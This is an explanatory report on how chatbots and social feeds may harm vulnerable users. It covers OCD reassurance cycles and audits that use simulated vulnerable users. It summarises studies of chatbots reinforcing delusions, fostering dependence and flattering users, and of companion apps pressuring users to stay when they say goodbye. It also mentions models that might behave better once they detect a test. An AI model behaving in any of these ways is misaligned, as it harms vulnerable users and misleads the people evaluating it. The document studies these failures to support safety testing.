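The result also depends on how much of the fear comes back after a soothing reply. The second chatbot leaves 85% of the fear for the next evening, so if less than that came back after soothing, soothing would do better on both ratings and recovery. This is what happens with an ordinary worry, which barely comes back. The example shows that the reply that gets the best ratings may not be the one that most helps recovery, but only data from patients can show how often this happens.

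### What researchers have observed so far

Most of the evidence is theory and clinical observation. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens what patients learn from exposure. They make six predictions and state what would disprove each one. One is that a patient's reasons for using a chatbot should predict the outcome of treatment better than how often she uses it. If frequency is the better predictor, their case for asking about reasons is weaker.

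Aboujaoude's account is based on what patients at the clinic have said and done, and Aboujaoude had noticed the pattern only within the previous year. Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots cause anxiety in people who had none before, but that research is at an early stage. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America reports a similar warning from other clinicians, who say chatbots can ease anxiety about an obsession in the moment but often strengthen the cycle over time. These warnings deserve some weight because they come from people who treat the disorder, but they aren't independent tests, since clinicians trained in the same theory would expect to see the same thing.

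*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) shows the behaviour more directly, using posts from an OCD forum on Reddit. Of 100 posts that mentioned AI, 31 described using it for a compulsion, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or getting help with a decision. One person wrote that their friends probably thought their OCD had improved, but they were now asking ChatGPT the questions instead. Another found ChatGPT harder to give up than Google because its answers were more specific. But someone else said that AI always ended their spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions.

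The posts can't establish Barkhuff's conclusion that chatbots in their current form harm people with OCD. They show that some people use chatbots this way and dislike it, but not whether those people's symptoms got worse or how many others had no reason to post. A single researcher chose and sorted the posts, and Barkhuff calls the study exploratory. The paper also gives January 2025 as the collection date but counts seven posts from 2026, so one of those dates must be wrong.

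*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes one patient in much more detail. "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression, began using ChatGPT in 2024 to write emails to customers. Over the next two years she turned to it whenever she felt uncertain. She would ask whether a message sounded aggressive, change it, and ask, "How about now?" When she applied to graduate schools, she asked it to predict whether she would get in. This made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop. She felt more confident in the short term, but over time she trusted her own judgment less.

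Hailey knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. When it warned her that a reply would be hard to read, she found the reply more believable, but she still asked whether it was only trying to please her. Making a chatbot blunter may do little to help someone like her, and might even make its reassurance more convincing. Armstrong used no standard measures and doesn't claim that ChatGPT caused the problem. Hailey had often sought reassurance from other people before she used a chatbot.

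Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, interviewed 24 adults who said they had OCD. One participant had received unprompted videos about a favourite food, including a video about a patient who ate a lot of it and developed fatty liver disease. The participant had since spent hours every day researching diet and health. In a case like this, a feed supplies the frightening thought and a search engine or chatbot supplies the reassurance, so an audit of only one product would miss the other's part in the cycle.

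Two other participants looked up their symptoms online. One could sometimes stop after finding a website that seemed reliable. The other felt better after seeing an answer, but then thought of more possibilities, kept searching and ended up messaging a doctor. The interviews took place in 2024 and covered technology in general, so they are better evidence about searching than about chatbots.

### Attempts to measure the effect

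Surveys can't yet separate cause from effect. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) asked 519 Polish adults who had used AI before a medical visit whether its information had made them more anxious about their health. The average answer was 3.75 out of 5, so many of them apparently were not reassured. But the study recruited people mainly through Instagram and had no comparison group. Someone with a worsening symptom might have become just as anxious by reading a leaflet. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* found that students who depended more on chatbots were also more anxious, but it measured both at the same time, so the reason may simply be that anxious students use chatbots more.

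*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that supports that explanation. The study followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is evidence against the simple claim that relying on a chatbot makes people more anxious, but it doesn't rule out the reassurance cycle, because the researchers measured dependence in general. A student who relies on AI for homework and one who asks it every night about a lump could get similar scores.

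At least one randomised trial is relevant, but it tested treatment rather than reassurance. Distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Talking to an AI about one's troubles evidently doesn't have to feed anxiety. We still don't know whether a general-purpose chatbot feeds it when someone asks the same frightened question every day. Researchers have mostly studied other topics. *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, found 13 articles, mainly about detecting the disorder, treating it and building tools.

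Safety tests may also miss the effect. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit with simulated patients in which conversations where the user sought reassurance received comparatively low concern scores. But each conversation lasted at most ten turns, while the cycle develops over days.

### When reassurance is the right answer

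Most requests for reassurance have nothing to do with a disorder. Someone who asks whether a swallowed apple pip is poisonous can read the answer and forget about it. In *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*, Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues (2026) examine cyberchondria, which is excessive searching for health information that worsens anxiety. They say that direct evidence that generative AI causes it has not yet been established, and that accessible information reassures some people and helps them understand their condition.

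A chatbot that refused to reassure anybody would fail all of these people, and it might not help those with OCD either. If it won't say whether a mole looks dangerous, an anxious person may take the refusal as bad news. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health advice, accepts that people with OCD and anxiety shouldn't use chatbots for reassurance. But it argues that expecting them to stay away completely is unrealistic, since the habit is slow and difficult to overcome, and many don't know they have a disorder or can't get therapy. It objects to developers who consider the distress caused by blanket warnings acceptable because the warnings protect everyone else.

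Some patients also find chatbots useful. Two further papers draw on the 24 interviews from 2024. *Examining the Roles of Technology Across the Health Care Journey* (Gupta, Occhino-Moede and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who relied heavily on an AI mental health tool and considered it "miles ahead" of past healthcare providers, one of whom had been dismissive. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2026) reports that most participants didn't want AI to replace clinicians, but one thought it could write good scripts for exposure exercises. Another valued hearing from an expert, during a bad spell, that their symptoms didn't mean they were insane. Even people in treatment for OCD sometimes want reassurance and feel that it helps. Grosshans, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue from a single patient's experience,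 in *Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders might lower the threshold*, that talking to a chatbot may make it easier to seek ordinary medical help.

Repetition, urgency and short-lived relief help distinguish the reassurance cycle from an ordinary worry. A person in the cycle repeats a question, perhaps in new words, although nothing has changed since the last answer. Waiting makes her uncomfortable, which is why Karr has clients put off asking for five minutes at first, then gradually longer. Each answer relieves her only for a while.

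No single message shows all of this. The first question about a mole looks the same whether the person will forget the answer or ask again every night for a year. A company's records can show repetition, and perhaps urgency if the messages arrive minutes apart, but someone usually has to ask the user how long the relief lasted. Repetition alone can mislead, because a person may ask again when a symptom changes or while waiting for test results. Medical checks have to come first. In the Polish survey, 144 of the 519 people said they had skipped a visit because AI suggested they didn't need one.

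Zaboski and colleagues propose asking how the person knew when to stop. Someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right, rather than when a task is done. By this test, Hailey's repeated "How about now?" looks more like reassurance seeking than editing. The test also applies to uses that sound therapeutic. A patient who asks a chatbot once to help plan her exposure exercises is probably using it well, but if she revises the plan every night until it feels "just right", the planning may have become a compulsion too.

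## How to test a product for harm to vulnerable users

A chatbot can advise nearly everyone well and still harm a few people, as Llama did after training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An assessor who reads a random batch of conversations can easily miss those people. A better test is to pose as a user with a known weakness, then as a similar user without it, and compare the results.

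### How many conversations it takes

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful. If an assessor reads 50 conversations chosen at random, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation, she would have to read 149.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Chance that 50 include none | Number needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
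|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 50% | almost zero | 5 |

Now suppose the harm falls entirely on 4% of users, and the chatbot harms them in half of their conversations. The overall rate is still 2%, but an assessor who poses as one of these users is very likely to see the harm within five conversations. She needs fewer conversations only if she chooses the right kind of user, so reading some conversations at random is still useful for finding problems nobody thought of.

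These figures also assume that the reader recognises every harmful conversation she reads. If she notices only half of them, she needs to read 299 random conversations instead of 149. Even if she notices all of them, reading 149 and finding no harm shows only that the rate is probably below 2%. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could pass that test while nearly 20,000 of them were harmful.

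Comparing groups takes more conversations than finding a single failure. If a chatbot gives harmful replies in 10 of 20 conversations with dependent users and 2 of 20 with other users, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 70 such tests.

### Choosing the users

A useful profile describes a person's vulnerability and what she wants from the conversation. The matched control wants the same thing and writes in the same way, but lacks the vulnerability. For the question about a mole, both users might have seen a doctor last week who told them it was harmless. One has asked the chatbot about it every night since, and the other is asking for the first time. If the chatbot treats them differently, their histories are the likely reason.

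Identical replies don't clear the product, so the assessor also has to judge whether each reply suits the person receiving it.

Most tests use a simulated user, because it can respond to whatever the chatbot writes. Others write the user's messages in advance. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which chatbots contributed to severe harm, such as suicide or psychosis. The researchers varied the users' age, sex and income to make 2,160 scenarios, and gave the same prepared messages to four models, including GPT-5. A language model judged that 37% of the replies made matters worse. Using the same messages makes the models easy to compare, but the user will continue towards a crisis however good the replies are.

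*DelusionEval* (2026) tests a chatbot by having it write the reply at each point in the chat histories of users who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking. The users' messages are authentic, but they answer the original chatbot, so the method can't show how a better reply would have changed the conversation. The researchers also limited most tests to 20 messages at a time because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details from longer excerpts.

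A profile should also specify what the user does after the chatbot gives a good answer. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) compared 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, varying how the teenager responded within the same scenario. When the teenager pushed back, the rate of failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, with increases in more than 80% of the chatbots. These figures are for chatbots without added instructions about teenage users. A test that stops after the first careful answer would miss these failures.

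### The SIM-VAIL audit

The most complete published example is SIM-VAIL (Weilnhammer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which replies that look supportive individually gradually strengthen the thinking behind a person's illness.

The researchers defined five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. They combined each with six things a user might seek:

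- agreement with a distorted belief
- reassurance that helps the person avoid something
- a close, exclusive bond with the chatbot
- agreement that the symptoms are nothing serious
- permission for a risky action
- admiration for suffering or an extreme state of mind

This made 30 profiles. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a user with each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, or 30 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations. It was instructed to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure. A conversation ended when Claude judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns, where a turn is one message and the reply to it. The median conversation had eight turns.

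Two Claude models also served as judges, one for whole conversations and one for single turns. They scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 measures relevant to mental health, such as encouraging dependence, reinforcing false beliefs, feeding avoidance through reassurance, and overall concern. Scoring every turn let the researchers see when a conversation started to go wrong, which a single score at the end would not have shown.

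They ran the same six kinds of request with a psychologically healthy adult as a control. The chatbots' responses were rated significantly less concerning with the healthy users. Much of the risk therefore depended on the user's vulnerability, not just on the request.

Concern rose as conversations went on. It was highest and rose most steeply for psychosis and mania, and it was lowest for OCD. Some conversations became gradually worse, some went wrong soon after the first turn, in some the chatbot recovered after a bad start, and the rest stayed at low risk throughout.

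The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5 was second lowest at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. But some chatbots with middling averages, including GPT-5, were much riskier with certain profiles than with others. A buyer choosing a chatbot for a clinic that treats bipolar disorder would need the scores for mania, because the overall ranking could be misleading.

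Of the six requests, reassurance raised the least concern. Chatbots may handle anxious users fairly well, but the test's design could also explain the result. The judge of single turns read each exchange without the earlier ones, so a fourth reassurance about the same worry looked much like the first. The judge of whole conversations saw the repetition, but only within one sitting.

On the 13 measures, dependence, avoidance and reassurance also formed a pattern of risk distinct from overt harms such as stigma or support for violence. OCD, depression and insecure attachment all tended towards this less overt pattern. An assessor concerned with fear should look at the reassurance score itself, since an overall concern score might hide the problem. She could also raise the same worry on ten different days, with the chatbot's memory switched on, and count how often it repeats a reassurance.

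### Whether clinicians agree with the judge

A language model's scores mean little until someone compares them with human judgments. *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the journal's reviews of SIM-VAIL, shows that the first version of the study relied on a single psychiatrist for this comparison. One reviewer wrote that the study had too little human validation to be persuasive. The researchers then recruited 27 doctors, who rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies or how the scoring model had rated them.

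The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the doctors' ratings, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The judge's scores therefore predicted a doctor's rating at least as well as another doctor's rating would.

That is an easy standard to meet, because the doctors often disagreed. If each rating is a shared opinion plus random error, and the error is equally large for every doctor, a judge that matched the shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of about √0.41, or 0.64, with any one doctor. By this rough calculation, the judge captured much of what the doctors agreed on, but not all of it. The panel also probably had little psychiatric expertise. Ten of the doctors stated a specialty or said they had none, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist's scores for whole conversations matched the judge's more closely, but the psychiatrist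 was one of the study's lead authors.

An assessor who copies the method should have at least two specialists rate each of the exchanges that matter most to her, such as repeated reassurance. Otherwise she can't tell whether the judge is poor or experts disagree on the question.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. The researchers found that when a model scored conversations in which it had been the chatbot, it rated them 0.9 points lower for concern than other models did. SIM-VAIL's scores for whole conversations avoid this problem because their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was not one of the nine chatbots tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the single turns, including its own replies. It also played the user in its own audit, and its overall score came from another Claude model. When OpenAI's GPT-5 served as both user and judge instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9,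 which was still lower than any other chatbot's in the main audit.

### Replacing one bad reply

A reviewer also pointed out that a chatbot might get worse in any long conversation with a person in crisis, whatever either side wrote, in which case there would be no "loop". To test this, the researchers took about 500 conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 for concern. They replaced the first such reply with a safer one, continued the conversation, and compared the result with a continuation from the original reply.

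The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version. Over the following five turns, scores averaged about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading. The improvement was small, but the simulated user still had instructions to push for a failure. A bad reply evidently makes further bad replies somewhat more likely, so an assessor can learn a lot from the first turn where the score jumps.

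The researchers also rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply to make it less pressing. This lowered the reply's score much more consistently. A test that compares vulnerable users with controls therefore needs to make their messages equally pressing. If the anxious user begs and the control only asks, any difference in the replies may be due to the begging rather than the anxiety.

### Testing the current version

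The companies have since replaced all nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL with newer models, so assessors can't use its scores to judge today's chatbots. In most model families the newer version was safer than the older one, but in the Grok family it was not, so assessors also can't assume that an update has made a chatbot safer.

*SimAI* (2026) tested somewhat later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with simulated vulnerable users and still found examples of harmful advice, sycophancy and uncritical agreement with delusions. Those models have also had successors. Published results will usually lag behind the product, so it's more practical to rerun the test than to wait for new results. Weilnhammer and colleagues have released their code, profiles and conversations, so an assessor can start with the same 30 simulated users and add frightened ones.

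She should run them on the product itself where possible. SIM-VAIL connected to the models through the developer interface, which leaves out much of what a consumer app adds, such as stored memories, hidden instructions and extra safety filters. These additions could make the app safer or more dangerous than the model alone.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

A test can also focus on a single moment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when someone tries to leave a conversation with a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. Many of these apps earn more if people stay longer, and a goodbye is a sign that the app is about to lose the user's attention. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11% and 23% included a goodbye, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

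The researchers audited six popular apps, using 200 conversations with each. GPT-4o wrote four casual messages as the user, and then the user said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the app's reply and decided whether it put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
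| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37% usually quoted from this audit is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted that the user would miss something. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as though it could physically stop the user from leaving.

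This happened after only four messages, so it didn't depend on a long relationship with the user. The audit can't show whether the companies trained or instructed their chatbots to do this, or whether the chatbots learned it from human writing. It also used no vulnerable profiles. An assessor could repeat the audit with a user who fears being abandoned and a control who doesn't, and check whether the chatbots put more pressure on the first.

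De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one experiment, people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, which were either taken from the audit or written as a neutral control. People could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, people read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

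| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that it's too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint, which plays on the fear of missing out, increased messages after the goodbye by up to 14 times, a figure that was widely reported. In absolute terms, people sent about three more messages and stayed less than a minute and a half longer. The hint worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations.

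People's ratings suggest that the hint worked by making them curious. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all the manipulative replies, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote a quick protest and left. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who assured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". These explanations rest on what people reported afterwards and on statistical analysis, so they are less certain than the increase itself.

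A product team that measured only the number of messages would have counted all five manipulative replies as improvements. The reply that described grabbing the user's arm and the one that pleaded also made people more inclined to quit, to complain to others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint, which kept people longest, did not measurably increase any of these reactions, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that waits for customers to object would probably drop the two cruder replies and keep the most effective one.

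### Testing a feed with invented teenagers

An assessor testing a feed has to signal a vulnerability through what they watch, because they can't ask the feed questions. In Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers posing as 13-year-olds opened three TikTok accounts in France. They watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else.

All three accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before they had shown any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, and up to half of the videos shown were sad or depressive. Within 45 minutes, two accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts, and all three had within three hours.

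The researchers then ran a more controlled test with 12 automated accounts. They copied part of the viewing history of one of the first accounts to a new one, waited half an hour, and collected at least 201 recommendations without watching any, so that collecting them would not change the feed. Baseline accounts watched only harmless videos. When sad videos made up 4.9% of the copied history, they made up almost 13% of the recommendations. When they made up 7.6% of the history, their share of the recommendations rose to 16%. Watching videos about self-harm also led to more of them being recommended, but the effect was weaker.

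Amnesty International describes the first result as more than doubling the share of harmful content. However, the original account watched the sad videos twice and skipped anything unrelated to mental health, so it sent a stronger signal than one would infer from the 4.9% figure. TikTok might respond just as strongly to someone who rewatches every cookery video. A second control account with an equally strong but harmless interest would show whether the feed amplifies sadness in particular. Even if it doesn't, the result matters because ordinary personalisation can still fill a sad child's feed with sad videos.

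When Amnesty International wrote to TikTok in March 2025, the company listed its well-being measures, most of which had existed at the time of a similar investigation in 2023. It did not respond to the new findings before publication. According to Particle's *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens Into Self‑Harm*, TikTok later objected that the method had produced a predetermined outcome. The objection is fair for the three hand-run accounts, since few teenagers rewatch every sad video and skip nearly all the others. On the automated accounts, the feed became sadder as the share of sad videos in the history rose, which answers part of the objection. But there were only 12 of these accounts, and Amnesty International itself calls for more research.

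The same method would work for fear. One account could linger on videos of emergency landings and skip air shows, while its control does the reverse. The assessor would then count how many frightening videos each account receives, including those unrelated to flying.

### What Meta found about real teenagers

Test accounts show how a feed responds to a signal, but not what real users see. Meta can study that directly, and Reuters described one of Meta's internal studies in October 2025. Deccan Chronicle published the full story as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

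Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies. Its researchers then checked a sample of what these teenagers had seen over three months by hand, looking for posts that emphasised certain body parts, judged people's figures or touched on disordered eating.

| | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
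| Posts related to body image or disordered eating | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All potentially upsetting posts, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

If each teenager counts equally, the average for the first kind of post is about 4.7%. Reporting only this average would have hidden that the unhappy teenagers saw three times as much of that kind of post as the others.

Meta's researchers wrote that their study could not establish whether Instagram had made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who already felt bad had looked for such posts. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The comparison fits that idea, but it would look the same if the teenagers had searched for the posts themselves. Meta could distinguish between these explanations by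 counting only posts that the feed had recommended and checking what each teenager had searched for or followed beforehand.

The study also tested Meta's existing screening software, which was designed to catch violations of Instagram's rules. The software failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that Meta thought might not suit teenagers. The researchers didn't find this very surprising, because Meta had only recently begun work on an algorithm to detect such content. An assessor who relied on Meta's own count of harmful posts would therefore have missed nearly all of it.

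Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer products. He said Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025. Repeating the study would show whether the gap between the two groups has also narrowed.

### When a test raises a false alarm

A simulated user that pushes for failure will find more failures than an ordinary person would. SIM-VAIL's results show where a chatbot is weak, but the University of Oxford, which helped lead SIM-VAIL, warns against reading them as estimates of how often such conversations happen in normal use. To find out how common the problem is, an assessor needs a sample of real conversations, which usually only the company can provide.

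A judge can also mistake good care for harm. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers pointed out that therapists treating psychosis often tell patients that their experiences are common, because watching anxiously for signs of relapse may make a relapse more likely. A scoring rule that penalises all such comments would mark down a chatbot for doing what a therapist does. The rule should describe when a behaviour becomes harmful and give examples of both harmful and harmless cases.

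Friends and relatives who have never heard of the reassurance cycle also tell people with OCD that everything is fine, so the reviewer asked whether a chatbot that does the same is any worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues answer that a chatbot should meet a higher standard than an untrained person because it is always available, serves a great many people and often seems authoritative. The choice of standard is a judgment about what companies owe their users, and an assessor should make it before testing because the same transcript could pass one standard and fail the other.

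### What a test can miss

A chatbot might behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot mentioned being tested, and the doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages as plausible or genuine. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses a stricter check. A judge compares a real transcript with one from a test and picks the more realistic one. If it picks the test transcript about half the time, it can't tell them apart. The researchers also search every transcript for signs that the model suspects a test. A model could still detect a test without mentioning it, so it is worth comparing test results with the company's records of real conversations.

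Simulated users may also be too extreme and too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated patients with eating disorders reached the top of the scale and language models gave less varied survey answers than real people. A chatbot that responds well to a textbook case of anxiety might still respond badly to a man who jokes about his heart every night but never says he is afraid. Clinicians could help by writing profiles of people who hide their fears.

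Ten turns is also a short conversation. Another reviewer of SIM-VAIL noted that people in some recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. When the researchers extended the conversations that had stopped early to ten turns, the average concern score rose by only 0.23 points. This suggests stopping early barely distorted the results, but it can't show what happens after a month.

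A company can train its chatbot to pass any public test, intentionally or not. SIM-VAIL is public, so anyone can rerun it, but it carries this risk. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations about serious mental health risks, protects its test material for this reason. An assessor can get some of the benefits of both approaches by starting with SIM-VAIL's public profiles and writing a few new ones that she never publishes.

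None of these tests measures what happens to a person after the conversation. Two people in different states of mind can type the same message, and a transcript doesn't record whether they slept that night. An assessor with access to consenting users could ask them how afraid they are and how strongly they want to ask again, before a conversation, right after it and the next day.

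## What is known about harm to mental health

To test whether feeds and chatbots harm mental health, researchers have run large trials in which people gave up social media and smaller trials with chatbots. The average effects are mostly small, but psychiatrists have described patients who got much worse while using a chatbot.

There is reasonable evidence that some users of these products end up worse off, much less evidence that optimising for engagement causes the harm, and almost none that adapting to each person's fears does. Someone who says the products harm mental health may mean any of these three claims.

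### Judging a claim of harm

PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 people who used Character.AI to chat with invented characters. People who used it intensely and had few friends offline tended to have lower well-being. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, although the headline suggests that chatbots make people lonelier.

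An assessor should check what the researchers measured, because a study of loneliness or screen time may not be evidence about anxiety, as well as whom they compared, how long they followed people, and whether the distress began before the heavy use. News reports often blur these points. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says in its headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the article describes a paper that linked extensive use to harm and also mentioned short-term benefits.

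As evidence of cause, the main kinds of study rank roughly in this order:

| Evidence | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who uses the product, so other differences tend to even out | It usually lasts only weeks, and people know which group they are in |
| Study that follows people over time | It can show whether heavy use or distress came first | Something else, such as a divorce, may cause both |
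| Clinical records | They describe real patients with diagnoses | Staff record only what they notice or ask about |
| Case report | It can reveal a new problem in detail | It can't show how common the problem is |

### Experiments with feeds

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 without telling them. Facebook left some posts containing positive words out of one group's feeds and some containing negative words out of another's. For comparison groups, it left out posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect.

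The largest of these effects was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also counted words instead of asking people how they felt, and someone might write less cheerfully just to match her friends' tone. The experiment became notorious because nobody had asked the users for specific consent. It is still useful because it changed only what the feed selected, not the rest of Facebook.

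Most later trials removed the whole product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Compared with people who stayed on Facebook, they reported less anxiety, and their well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger pair of later trials, run before the 2020 election with more than 35,000 people. Some left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the comparison groups left for one. Relative to the comparison groups, those who left for six weeks improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If the scores follow a bell curve, a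 random person who left Facebook for six weeks would feel better than a random person from the comparison group only about 52% of the time.

People who take a break from Facebook for a study know they are doing so, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. According to court filings that became public in 2025, people who left Facebook for a week in an internal Meta study reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and called its method flawed for a similar reason. Expectations could explain that result, but they could also explain the small effects in the published trials, so Meta's objection applies to those trials too.

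### The dispute over teenagers

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational, and that young people who already have problems use social media differently.

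Estimates of the link between technology use and teenagers' well-being differ partly because studies count different technologies and different teenagers. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed some of the same surveys in 2022, looking at social media alone instead of all screens, and at girls separately. They found typical associations for girls of between −0.11 and −0.24, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Both results can be right, because including television and boys can weaken the measured link between social media and girls' distress. Neither analysis shows whether the technology use or the distress came first.

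Studies that follow the same children over time disagree about whether heavier social media use leads to later symptoms. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children. When children used social media more than they usually did, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, but a rise in symptoms didn't predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils for three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms of anxiety or depression. Both studies relied on children's reports of their own use, a crude measure that doesn't capture what they saw.

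Haidt's side has good reason to doubt that trials capture the full effect. A girl who quits Instagram on her own may lose touch with her friends, but if her whole school quit together, the students might start meeting in the park. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) came closer to measuring such a shared effect by using the fact that Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college. This supports a real effect on a whole community, though the effect was again small and the study covered only college students.

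The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, but accepted that some individuals are harmed. Given the evidence on both sides, a large average effect on teenagers looks unlikely, but a small one is plausible.

### Small averages and serious harm

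Suppose a product makes 5% of its users worse by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average harm is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 standard deviations

This is about the size of the effects in the 2020 trials. The average would be the same if everyone got worse by 0.05, a barely noticeable amount.

These two cases are hard to tell apart in a trial. When only 5% of people are affected, their decline makes the scores in their group about 2% more spread out than in the other group. Even a trial with 20,000 people would have only a somewhat better than even chance of detecting that difference. Recruiting people who are likely to be vulnerable and analysing them separately is much more efficient, provided the researchers choose the right people.

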